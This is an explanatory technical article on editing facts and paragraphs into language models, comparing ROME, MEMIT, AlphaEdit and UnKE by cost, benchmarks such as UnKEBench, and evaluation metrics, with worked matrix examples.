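# Editing Passages of Text into Language Models: What Each Method Costs and How Well It Works

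## What is a text edit, and how is its success measured?

Knowledge editing changes how a language model answers a particular question by altering the numbers inside the model, without retraining it from scratch. The first editing methods inserted one short fact at a time. Newer ones insert a paragraph, a poem or a piece of code, and these longer and more complex edits have tended to require more resources.

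A language model learns from a fixed body of text, so its answers go out of date. *AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that still places the latest Olympics in Tokyo when the answer should be Paris. The model's owner could retrain it on newer text, but *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as prohibitively expensive for each update. *UniEdit*, a benchmark paper, adds that training on new material can wipe out old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An edit is a much smaller, deliberate change to a trained model so that it gives a new answer to a given question while its other answers stay the same.

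### From a single fact to a paragraph

Researchers write a structured fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Wellington, twin city, Sydney). One standard test case changes the object of this triple to Sheffield. The edited model has to produce one new word, which is easy to check.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AKEW*, had ChatGPT turn the Wellington fact into an encyclopedia-style paragraph. It starts with Sheffield's industrial heritage, goes back to the twelfth century, doesn't mention Wellington until the third sentence and ends with partnerships in education and business. A single clause contains the update, but a model that gives this paragraph as its answer must get all of it right and in order. The paragraphs in this dataset are on average about eleven times as long as the bare facts, and ChatGPT could extract roughly six separate triples from each.

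Users may also ask about any of the facts in a text, and nobody specifies in advance which ones. Liu and colleagues give the example of a company takeover, where the announcement names the new parent company, the incoming chief executive and the changed reporting lines.

### The parts of a model that an editor touches

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it computes a probability for each token that could come next, takes one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a question $x$ is therefore a product:

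$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The probability of generating an exact passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If an edit raises every token of a 100-token paragraph to a probability of 0.99, a model that samples from these probabilities still has only about a 37 per cent chance of producing the exact paragraph. Editing tests usually make this easier by running the model at a "temperature" of 0.001. The model then picks the most probable token nearly every time, so each target token only has to be more probable than the alternatives. One wrong token can still change the rest of the answer, because every later token depends on it.

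The model arrives at these probabilities through a stack of layers. Llama3-8B, the Meta model on which many of the comparisons run, has 32 of them. At each layer the model holds one vector per token, the hidden state, and each layer revises that vector by adding two terms to it:

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$$

Here $h_t^{l}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$. The layer's attention part produces $a_t^{l}$, which adds information from earlier tokens. Its feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), produces $m_t^{l}$ and works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries of these matrices are the model's weights. Because attention uses only earlier tokens, the last token is the only one in a question whose hidden state can include information from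 the whole question.

Most editors need gradient steps at some point. In one gradient step, the computer runs the model on the target text and computes an error, usually $-\log P(y \mid x)$, which is large when the target is improbable. It then passes the error back through the layers and slightly adjusts some chosen numbers to reduce it. Those numbers may be the weights, as in ordinary training, or a single vector added to one hidden state while every weight stays frozen. Optimizing the vector means adjusting a few thousand numbers instead of millions, but every step still requires a forward and backward pass through the model.

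### One test item from start to finish

Later papers on paragraph editing repeatedly use UnKEBench, a test that Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Everything Is Editable*. It contains 1,000 "counterfactual" texts from an older collection, ConflictQA, whose creators wanted to separate what a model has memorised from material that contradicts it. If a model recites one of these texts after an edit, it probably learned the text from the edit.

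One text that Deng and colleagues use to show how they construct a test item is about a George Rankin. It describes more than ten years in politics, two terms on a city council, a recent election as state representative and campaigning on the environment and social justice, and it concludes that Rankin is a political figure. ChatGPT wrote the rest of the item, which includes a question that the text answers, "What is George Rankin's occupation?", and a reworded version, "What does George Rankin do for a living?" The item also includes short sub-questions with answers of at most 15 tokens, such as how long Rankin has been in politics (over a decade) and which causes Rankin has championed.

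The editor uses the original question and the paragraph to change the model's weights. The edited model then answers the original question, the reworded one, the sub-questions, and questions unrelated to the edit. To create the unrelated questions, Deng and colleagues took the entities in each text as topics, looked up related facts on Wikipedia and turned them into question-answer pairs. They also added five multiple-choice questions per item from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models. In the main experiment, they restore the original weights before each new item, so the scores are for a model with exactly one edit.

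Some quirks of this design affect how to read the results. The expected answer to the occupation question is the whole paragraph, so a model that replied "Rankin is a politician" would score badly despite being right. The rewordings are mild because Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT redo any that scored below 0.9 on a computed similarity to the original. The label "counterfactual" does not fit every text. For example, Jiang and colleagues print a sample item that explains how cone cells let animals see colour. This is school biology, so an unedited model could presumably supply much of it.

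### AKEW and EditEverything

AKEW, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, gives each update as a structured fact, as a paragraph, and as a set of triples that ChatGPT extracted from the paragraph. Two of its three parts use invented facts, such as the truck maker Iveco producing the iPhone 5. These facts come from older datasets, 975 from CounterFact and 436 from MQuAKE-CF, and ChatGPT wrote paragraphs around them. The third part, WikiUpdate, has 1,067 real changes, such as Rishi Sunak becoming the British head of government. Its passages come from Wikipedia and are more than twice as long as the ones ChatGPT wrote.

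Wu and colleagues edit the model with the paragraph and then ask it for the single new fact. Jiang and colleagues use the same paragraphs but ask for the whole text back, and they report results only for the two invented parts. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, use only CounterFact, because the other two parts lack the data for testing reworded questions. These comparisons therefore make little use of the real-world updates, which are the ones a model's owner would want.

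Jiang and colleagues built EditEverything to include text other than encyclopedia prose. It combines school mathematics problems, Python programming tasks and chemistry questions with fictional news and poetry, which were generated with GPT-4o so that no model could already know them. The longest target is 458 tokens. *DynEdit* (2026) still tested on both EditEverything and UnKEBench in late 2026.

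### What the scores measure

Three properties measure an edit's success. Edit success is how closely the edited model's answer to the original question matches the target text. Generalisation is how closely its answer matches that text when the question is reworded. Locality is how little the edit changes answers to unrelated questions.

For a structured fact, evaluators can check whether the model's most probable answer exactly matches the target, such as "Sheffield". With a paragraph, as *ManiEdit* (2026) points out, a model may give the essential information in different words and fail such a test. Evaluators therefore measure similarity to the target, whether or not the target is true. One of Jiang and colleagues' examples gives $\log_x(y^3) = 2$ and asks for $\log_y(x^4)$. The correct value is 6, but the target text contains an algebra error and ends at 3/8. Models edited with MEMIT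 and AlphaEdit, two editors designed for single facts, answered 6 and so missed the target, while the model edited with AnyEdit answered 3/8.

ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording through the longest common subsequence: the longest run of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that run has length $L$, the target $m$ words and the answer $n$ words, a common form of the score is

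$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

If the target is "He has served as a city council member for two terms" and the answer is "He served two terms as a city council member", the longest sequence of words they share in order is "He served as a city council member". That sequence has seven words and the two sentences have 20 in total, so the ROUGE-L score is 2 × 7/20, or 70 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The answer loses 30 points even though its meaning is intact, so ROUGE-L works best as a test of recitation.

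BLEU counts how many short word sequences in the answer, typically of one to four words, also occur in the target, and penalizes answers that are too short. FactScore was originally designed to split a long text into small claims and count how many a source supports. Deng and colleagues apply it to the sub-questions, where it measures the accuracy of the short answers. Liu and colleagues have a language model judge the answers instead, so that repeating the passage's wording does not count as having learned its facts.

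The column that most papers print first is "BERT Score", a misleading name because the column can hold different quantities in different papers. The original BERTScore compares two texts token by token, and *ManiEdit* describes this version. Deng and colleagues, and later Jiang and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues, instead compute the similarity of two sentence embeddings. A small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns each text into a single vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, times 100.

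Two texts on the same subject get similar embeddings even when their details disagree, and that lifts the floor a long way. Jiang and colleagues scored the models before any edit:

| Unedited model | Texts | "BERT Score", original / reworded question | ROUGE-L, original / reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | UnKEBench | 63.18 / 62.73 | 23.67 / 23.52 |
| Llama3-8B | AKEW (CounterFact) | 64.03 / 40.20 | 15.74 / 5.52 |
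| Qwen2.5-7B | UnKEBench | 64.18 / 64.39 | 25.88 / 24.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AKEW (CounterFact) | 65.50 / 44.74 | 18.24 / 17.29 |

A score of 75 on UnKEBench is therefore weak, about a third of the way from the unedited model's score to that of a perfect copy. MEMIT averaged 75.90 in Deng and colleagues' experiment, and an answer they print from a model edited with it gives some idea of the quality at that level. The target text says Charles Strachey was a Liberal member of parliament from 1868 to 1874. The edited model wrote fluently about a British lawyer and politician of that name, but said he died in 1867 and helped to pass an act in 1870.

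Deng and colleagues checked their automatic measures against human ratings. Three annotators rated 36 outputs per editor from 1 to 5, and for the original questions every measure correlated with their ratings at above 0.9. But each correlation rests on only five points, one per editor, and two of those editors damaged the model's output so badly that their ratings never reached 1.5. The measures can evidently distinguish a ruined answer from a good one, but these correlations don't show whether a lead of 99 over 98 is meaningful to a reader.

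Locality has been the most poorly measured criterion. The early papers relied on MMLU. Xiong and colleagues, who built dedicated locality tests in 2025, objected that MMLU barely distinguishes between editors, because reported accuracy changed by little more than a point whichever one was used. Evaluators can instead compare the model's full answers before and after the edit. An unedited model then scores 100 by definition, and any lower score means the edit damaged the model.

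### Three kinds of cost

The bill for an edit has three parts, and papers often quote only one of them. For $n$ edits and $q$ later questions, the total computing time is roughly

$$T = P + nE + qD$$

$P$ is precomputation, the work an editor requires once per model before the first edit. ROME (another single-fact editor) and MEMIT both need statistics from about 100,000 Wikipedia samples. According to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025), this means about 44 million hidden vectors for each edited layer, and takes 36 hours on one GPU for the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J and about 40 for Llama2-7B. The same paper found that less than 0.3 per cent of those vectors are enough, which cuts precomputation to a few minutes. Without that reduction, 40 hours spread over 1,000 edits adds 144 seconds to each.

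$E$ is edit time, the seconds needed to apply one edit after preparation. Jiang and colleagues report averages between about 16 and 28 seconds on UnKEBench, depending on the editor. Someone who makes only a few edits with the original recipe therefore spends almost all of the time on $P$, which a table of seconds per edit leaves out.

$D$ is the extra time needed for each later question. It is zero for an editor that only changes existing weights, since the edited model has the same number of weights as before. Deng and colleagues also tested leaving the weights unchanged and putting the target paragraph in the prompt before the question. This requires no optimisation, but the model has to read the paragraph again for every question.

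## How do ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit write in a single fact?

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are locate-then-edit methods that follow the same steps. They pick a token and a layer, search by gradient steps for a vector there that makes the model give the new answer, and then use a formula to compute a weight change that makes the model produce this vector without intervention. The methods differ mainly in that formula, and newer editors for paragraphs reuse much of it.

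### Finding the place to edit

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The researchers first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model, retrieves a fact. Their technique, causal tracing, starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model normally completes with "Seattle". They add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. They then repeat the noisy run, each time restoring one hidden state to its original value, and measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

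Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

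This pattern holds on average but has clear exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". ROME edits at the last subject token anyway. When Meng and colleagues tried other tokens and layers, the edits worked less well on reworded prompts or changed the model's answers about other subjects. A user needs to do the tracing only once per model, or can copy the layers from an earlier paper.

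### ROME, step by step

ROME changes only one matrix, $W$, the second of the two in a single layer's MLP. In GPT-2 XL, $W$ turns a key $k$, a vector of 6,400 numbers, into a value $v$, a vector of 1,600 numbers. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a lookup table in which $Wk = v$, where the key identifies the subject and the value encodes what the model has stored about it. An edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome should keep the tower's key and give it a new value.

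To get the key, ROME puts 20 different short random prefixes in front of "Eiffel Tower", runs the model on each text, and averages the inputs to $W$ at the last token. It uses several prefixes because the input at that token depends on the words before it. Without the prefixes, the overall editing score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

Next comes target-vector optimisation, the search for the new value $v_*$:

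$$v_* = \arg\min_z \left[ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \; + \; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big) \right]$$

Here $z$ is a candidate vector, and $P_z$ gives the model's probabilities when $z$ replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token. The prompt $p$ is something like "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and $o^*$ is the new object, "Rome". The $x_j$ are the $N$ random prefixes. The logarithm term shrinks as "Rome" becomes more probable. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. ROME applies it to the prompt $p'$, "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower after the edit changes its location. The constant $\beta$ weights this term.

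ROME takes at most 20 gradient steps and stops early once the error falls below 0.05. Each step processes every prefixed prompt, so a full 20-step search with 20 prefixes processes 400 short prompts. The search doesn't change the weights. It produces a vector that would make the model give the right answer if it were inserted in the right place.

The weight change does that:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

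Here $\hat{W}$ is the edited matrix, $k_*$ is the subject's key, and $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the value the model should produce and the one it produces now. The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row. $C$ is the sum of $kk^{\top}$ over many keys from ordinary text, so it measures how heavily the model uses each direction in the space of keys. The added matrix is a single column times a single row, called a rank-one matrix, which is where ROME gets its name.

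Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ cancels the fraction's denominator and leaves $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. Many other matrices also satisfy this equation, but this one changes the values of the stored keys least, as measured by the sum of squared errors.

### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

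At present $Wk_* = (2, 1)$, so the gap is $(0, 4)$. Suppose also that the stored keys are three copies of $(1, 0)$ and one of $(0, 1)$. Then $C$ has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(\tfrac{1}{3}, 1)$, and the denominator is $\tfrac{4}{3}$. The formula gives

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{3}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{1}{3} & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

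The new matrix maps $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 1+4) = (2, 5)$, which is exactly the target.

The edit also introduces errors for the keys already stored. The common key $(1, 0)$ used to give $(2, 0)$ and now gives $(2, 1)$, an error of 1. The rare key $(0, 1)$ used to give $(0, 1)$ and now gives $(0, 4)$, an error of 3. Without $C$ in the formula, both errors would be 2, and the total squared error over the four stored keys would be 16 instead of 12. Including $C$ lowers the total by putting more of the error on the key that occurs less often.

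### How well ROME worked

Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 invented facts in GPT-2 XL. After editing, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in essentially every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, it gave the correct object the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. Some edits had sensible consequences. For example, after an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model wrote that Loch Lomond was nearby.

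ROME edits work in only one direction, because the key comes from the subject. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. ROME also handles only one fact at a time.

### MEMIT: many facts and several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) found in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* that repeating ROME for each new fact on GPT-J worked well up to 10 edits, but performance had begun to degrade by 32. Their alternative, MEMIT, first finds a target vector for every fact and then writes all the facts together.

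For a given layer, MEMIT puts the new keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K_1$ and the new values as the columns of $V_1$. It then looks for the weight change $\Delta$ that minimises the squared errors on the old and new keys combined. The solution is

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^{\top}]$$

$\mathbb{E}[kk^{\top}]$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over keys from ordinary text, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old keys count.

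ROME must match the new fact's target exactly, while MEMIT allows some error on it to reduce the errors on old facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between their objectives. In the two-number example, with $C_0$ equal to the earlier $C$, MEMIT's matrix maps $(1, 1)$ to about $(2, 3.29)$ instead of the target $(2, 5)$. Compared with ROME, this reduces the error on the common key from 1 to 0.57 and the error on the rare key from 3 to 1.71. The same compromise may explain why Meng and colleagues found that, with only a few edits to real models, ROME's edits worked better than MEMIT's on reworded prompts.

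When Meng and colleagues raised $\lambda$, fluency and answers to unrelated questions improved, but the edits got weaker. The best balance on GPT-J was around 10,000, though they settled on 15,000. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) also uses 15,000 for GPT-J but 4,000 for a LLaMA model, so $\lambda$ may need to be tuned for each new model.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, usually layers 4 to 8 in Llama3-8B. It searches for one target vector per fact at layer 8 and measures the gap between that vector and the current hidden state. It changes layer 4 to close a fifth of the gap, then runs the model again to measure what remains. It then aims to close a quarter of the remainder at layer 5, a third at layer 6, half at layer 7 and all of it at layer 8. If each change closed exactly its intended share, every layer would contribute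 a fifth of the original gap. Because MEMIT measures the gap again after each change, later layers can compensate if earlier ones close too little of it.

On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found that editing more layers made the edits more successful and did less damage to other facts, while editing late layers worked considerably worse. After 10,000 invented facts were written in at once, the edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 98.9 per cent of cases, or 88.6 per cent when the prompts were reworded. Its accuracy on similar subjects fell from 83.5 per cent to 73.7 per cent.

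### AlphaEdit: staying out of the way of stored keys

A model's owner who makes edits as news comes in can't write them all at once. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a test in which MEMIT wrote 2,000 facts into GPT-J one after another. The model's answers about neighbouring facts got steadily worse, and it lost some of the earlier edits, though only about a third as many as with ROME.

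*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the compromise in MEMIT's formula: every update trades some old knowledge for new, and the losses add up. AlphaEdit instead confines the weight change $\Delta$ to directions that the stored keys don't use. If $K_0$ holds the stored keys as columns, the change must satisfy $\Delta K_0 = 0$. Then $(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$, so every stored key keeps its old value. The allowed directions form the null space of $K_0$.

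To find these directions, AlphaEdit decomposes $K_0K_0^{\top}$, which is the same kind of matrix as $C$, into perpendicular directions. Each has a number, its eigenvalue, that measures how heavily the stored keys use it. In a real model hardly any eigenvalue is exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. They place the unused directions side by side in a matrix $\hat{U}$ and compute $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$. Multiplying a weight change by $P$ removes everything that would act on the used directions. The full formula is

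$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1}$$

$K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits, which AlphaEdit also tries to preserve, and the identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large changes. MEMIT's formula for successive edits has $K_0K_0^{\top}$ in place of $I$ and has no $P$.

The earlier example needs a small alteration to show the effect. Suppose that all the stored keys are $(1, 0)$, so nothing uses the second direction. Adding 4 to the bottom-right entry of $W$ changes only that direction:

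$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new key $(1, 1)$ now gives the target $(2, 5)$, and the stored key $(1, 0)$ still gives $(2, 0)$. AlphaEdit's formula includes a penalty on large changes, so it would add only 2 here, half the change needed. The formula can make an edit only if the new key has a component in a direction that the stored keys don't use. If the new key were also $(1, 0)$, for example, $P$ would reduce it to zero and the formula would change nothing.

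Fang and colleagues wrote 2,000 invented facts into Llama3-8B in batches of 100. They measured how often the model preferred the new object to the old one, and how often it still preferred the correct object for similar subjects:

| Editor | New fact preferred (%) | Similar subjects still correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 67.9 |

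Choosing at random between the two objects would score 50 in both columns, so ROME and MEMIT had severely damaged the model. The gap between these methods and AlphaEdit depends on the model, though. On GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.6 per cent on the new facts in the same test, and AlphaEdit scored 99.8.

The table also shows that accuracy on similar subjects fell by more than 21 points with AlphaEdit, even though Fang and colleagues prove that the edit leaves the values of stored keys unchanged. The proof covers only the keys in the sample, and a similar subject can have a key that the sample doesn't represent well. Even for the sampled keys, the protection is approximate because of the 0.01 cut-off.

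Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the published code and got nearly the same scores on Llama3-8B, 99.3 and 69.0. Performance remained stable through 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. The results carried over unevenly to newer models. On the small Llama3.2-1B, for example, 91.7 per cent of edits succeeded, but accuracy on similar subjects fell from 85.1 to 60.0 per cent. They attribute the unevenness to assumptions about model design that don't hold for newer families such as Phi-3, which merges matrices that the Llama models keep separate.

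### Where the computing time goes

These editors change the weights in a single calculation, but they first run a gradient search for each new fact to find the target vector that the calculation needs. People often call the editors "closed-form", and *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* describes them as working without additional training. Both descriptions fit only the weight update, because the search for the target vector is itself an optimisation.

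The search also takes most of the time. When Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J with MEMIT, the gradient steps that find the target vectors took 6.54 hours, about 88 per cent of the total, and updating the weights took 0.90 hours. They ran the searches one at a time, but the searches don't depend on each other, so running them in parallel would save much of that time. ROME can't run its searches in parallel when it makes a series of edits, because each edit changes the model before the next search begins.

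| Work | How often | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key statistics from Wikipedia | Once per model | One layer | Five or six layers | Five or six layers, plus the projection $P$ |
| Search for a target vector | Once per fact | Up to 20 gradient steps | 20 to 25 gradient steps | 20 to 25 gradient steps |
| Weight change | Once per fact or batch | Rank-one formula | A large matrix inversion in each layer | A large matrix inversion in each layer |

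MEMIT's weight updates spend most of their time on matrix inversions. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 numbers, so the matrix to invert has about 268 million entries. MEMIT does one inversion per layer for each batch, so a single edit takes as much inversion time as a batch of 10,000 facts. ROME can invert its matrix $C$ once and reuse the result, because $C$ doesn't depend on the new fact. AlphaEdit also computes $P$ only once, and Fang and colleagues describe its extra time as negligible.

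### What the precomputation consists of

The precomputation runs Wikipedia text through the model, records the key $k$ at every token in the layer to be edited, and adds up $kk^{\top}$, without any gradient steps. Each edited layer needs its own statistics. According to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, one layer takes about 6 hours on GPT-J and 8 on Llama2-7B, which is why the totals for MEMIT reach 36 and 40 hours.

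Papers usually give the amount of text as 100,000 samples, but they define a sample differently. The ROME paper by Meng and colleagues describes 100,000 key vectors, while Fang and colleagues describe 100,000 subject-relation-object triples. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* counts 44 million tokens for MEMIT, which would fit 100,000 passages of about 440 tokens each. Because 44 million vectors is 440 times as many as 100,000, comparing preparation times requires knowing which count a paper used.

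The formula shows why a tiny fraction of this text is enough. MEMIT has to invert $C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}$, a sum of terms of the form $kk^{\top}$. This sum has an inverse only if it includes as many linearly independent keys as there are numbers in a key. That takes at least 6,400 keys for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J, including the new fact's key.

In practice, editing quality dropped with only the minimum number of tokens. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* reports that twice the minimum, about 32,000 tokens for GPT-J, gave nearly the same results as all 44 million. On Llama2-7B, MEMIT needed about ten times the minimum because many of the model's keys pointed in similar directions. For small batches, it also needed a small correction to make the matrix invertible. The paper recommends ten times the minimum as a general rule.

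These tests covered single edits and batches, but not long series of edits or the model's general abilities. They also didn't include AlphaEdit. ROME and MEMIT need the statistics to form a matrix that they can invert, while AlphaEdit uses them to find directions that the model doesn't use. A small sample could easily miss directions that the model does use, and AlphaEdit would then treat them as safe to change.

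### What has replaced these editors

The results for ROME and MEMIT date from 2022 and come mostly from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are now very old models. AlphaEdit improved on both methods for long series of short facts. All three do poorly on paragraphs, and researchers have moved on to UnKE, AnyEdit and later methods for those.

Newer editors still work in much the same way. *AnyEdit++* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard edit as optimising a vector and then modifying the model's weights, and it keeps both steps for long texts. Its editor splits a text into segments, searches for a target vector for each, and then writes all the vectors into the model with a least-squares update like MEMIT's. A longer text therefore needs more searches, but the final weight update still comes from a formula.

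## Why do single-fact editors fail on paragraphs, and what does UnKE do instead?

When ROME or MEMIT edits a model to recite a paragraph, the model usually writes about the right subject but makes up the details. UnKE (Unstructured Knowledge Editing), which Deng and colleagues introduced together with UnKEBench, gets nearly every word right. Like ROME and MEMIT, UnKE searches for one target vector per text, but it puts that vector at the end of the question and trains a whole layer to produce it, instead of using a formula to compute a change to one matrix.

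### The right topic with invented details

Deng and colleagues used UnKEBench to compare the editors on Llama2-7B-Chat, a Meta chat model from 2023. "Similarity" here is the embedding score that most papers call "BERT Score".

| Editor | Similarity, original / reworded question | ROUGE-L, original / reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 76.5 / 74.3 | 45.1 / 39.1 |
| MEMIT | 75.9 / 74.5 | 41.0 / 38.8 |
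| UnKE | 99.6 / 93.1 | 98.7 / 77.7 |

Newer models score about 63 for similarity on this test before any edit, so 76 is a modest gain. The human annotators saw the same gap between the editors, rating the correctness of ROME's answers at an average of 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 5, MEMIT's at 3.25 and UnKE's at 4.78. On a second model, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat from Alibaba, MEMIT scored 74.7 for similarity and UnKE 96.5.

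The Charles Strachey text, which the MEMIT-edited model garbled in the earlier example, illustrates these results. After the UnKE edit, the model repeated the text word for word, including Strachey's support for social reform and workers' rights. After the ROME edit, its output gave Strachey a key role in passing the Reform Act of 1832, 36 years before the target text places him in parliament.

Deng and colleagues credit ROME and MEMIT with writing in a few key points here, such as "political" and "parliamentary reform", but that may be too generous, because an unedited model could have written something very similar. The question itself mentions politics and law, and the target text refers to social reform, not parliamentary reform. Both answers also have an introduction followed by a numbered list, which is how chat models often answer such questions, while the target is a plain paragraph.

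### Editing without a subject

ROME and MEMIT were designed to edit at the last token of a fact's subject. Deng and colleagues argue that a paragraph has no single subject to edit, and they count more than five entities in about 90 per cent of the UnKEBench texts. To test how much the subject matters, they ran both editors on short facts, once at the last token of the subject and once at the last token of the question.

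The facts came from KEBench, a test set that Wei, Pang and colleagues introduced in *Stable Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2024). It contains 1,000 changed facts, such as the British prime minister changing from Truss to Sunak. Each fact has a question and a ChatGPT rewording of that question. The last row of the table shows UnKE's result on the same test set.

| Editor | Edited token | Correct on original question (%) | Correct on reworded question (%) |
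|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Last of the subject | 77.9 | 68.4 |
| ROME | Last of the question | 44.1 | 23.6 |
| MEMIT | Last of the subject | 74.8 | 64.3 |
| MEMIT | Last of the question | 37.6 | 27.1 |
| UnKE | Last of the question | 94.3 | 86.4 |

ROME and MEMIT clearly depend on the subject position, but it's less clear that this explains their failure on paragraphs. ROME locates the subject in the question, not in the answer. The UnKEBench questions about George Rankin and Charles Strachey each name their subject, so an editor could use those names no matter how many entities the paragraph contains.

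UnKE's row also shows that editing at the last token can work, since UnKE edits there and does better than ROME or MEMIT at either position. The experiment therefore shows only that the ROME and MEMIT updates work badly at the end of a question, a narrower finding than the one Deng and colleagues draw from it.

A better argument for moving the edit to the last token is that the model has processed the whole question by then, so an editor can tie the paragraph to that specific question. When the model processes "Strachey", it hasn't yet reached the words that show whether the question is about politics, law or family, so an edit at that token has to work without this information.

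### Whether one matrix is too small

Deng and colleagues also argue that a single MLP matrix can't represent something as rich as a paragraph. To support this, they ran MEMIT on CounterFact facts and UnKEBench texts, always editing five neighbouring layers but varying where those five began. They expected edits to the early layers to work best if models stored knowledge there, but the starting layer made little difference for either kind of text. They concluded that models spread knowledge over the whole network, including its attention parts, and that an editor should therefore change more than the MLP.

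This inference has a serious problem because the success of an edit is very weak evidence of where a model stores a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J got right. They then edited the facts with ROME at different layers and compared edit success with the tracing results. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer they tested except the last, even though tracing placed many facts elsewhere.

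Deng and colleagues cite this study, and it does support their view that many facts lie outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. But if an edit can succeed far from where the model stores a fact, equal success at many layers can't show that knowledge is stored everywhere. Meng and colleagues had conjectured in the ROME paper that any middle MLP layer could store any given fact equally well, which would produce the same flat curve.

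The flat curve has even less to do with capacity, since it was also flat for short facts, which MEMIT handles well. For paragraphs, MEMIT's similarity score at its usual layers is only 76, so there was little successful editing to compare between layers. The main results are more informative, and they count against the capacity explanation, because ROME changed one matrix and scored 76.5, while MEMIT changed five and scored 75.9.

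Later experiments make the capacity argument hard to defend. Xiong and colleagues trained only the second MLP matrix of one layer in Llama3-8B, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits, and reached a similarity of 99.95 on UnKEBench. One matrix evidently has room for a paragraph as long as those in the benchmark. Jiang and colleagues kept MEMIT's formula and its five layers but used several target vectors per text, and similarity rose to 97.8.

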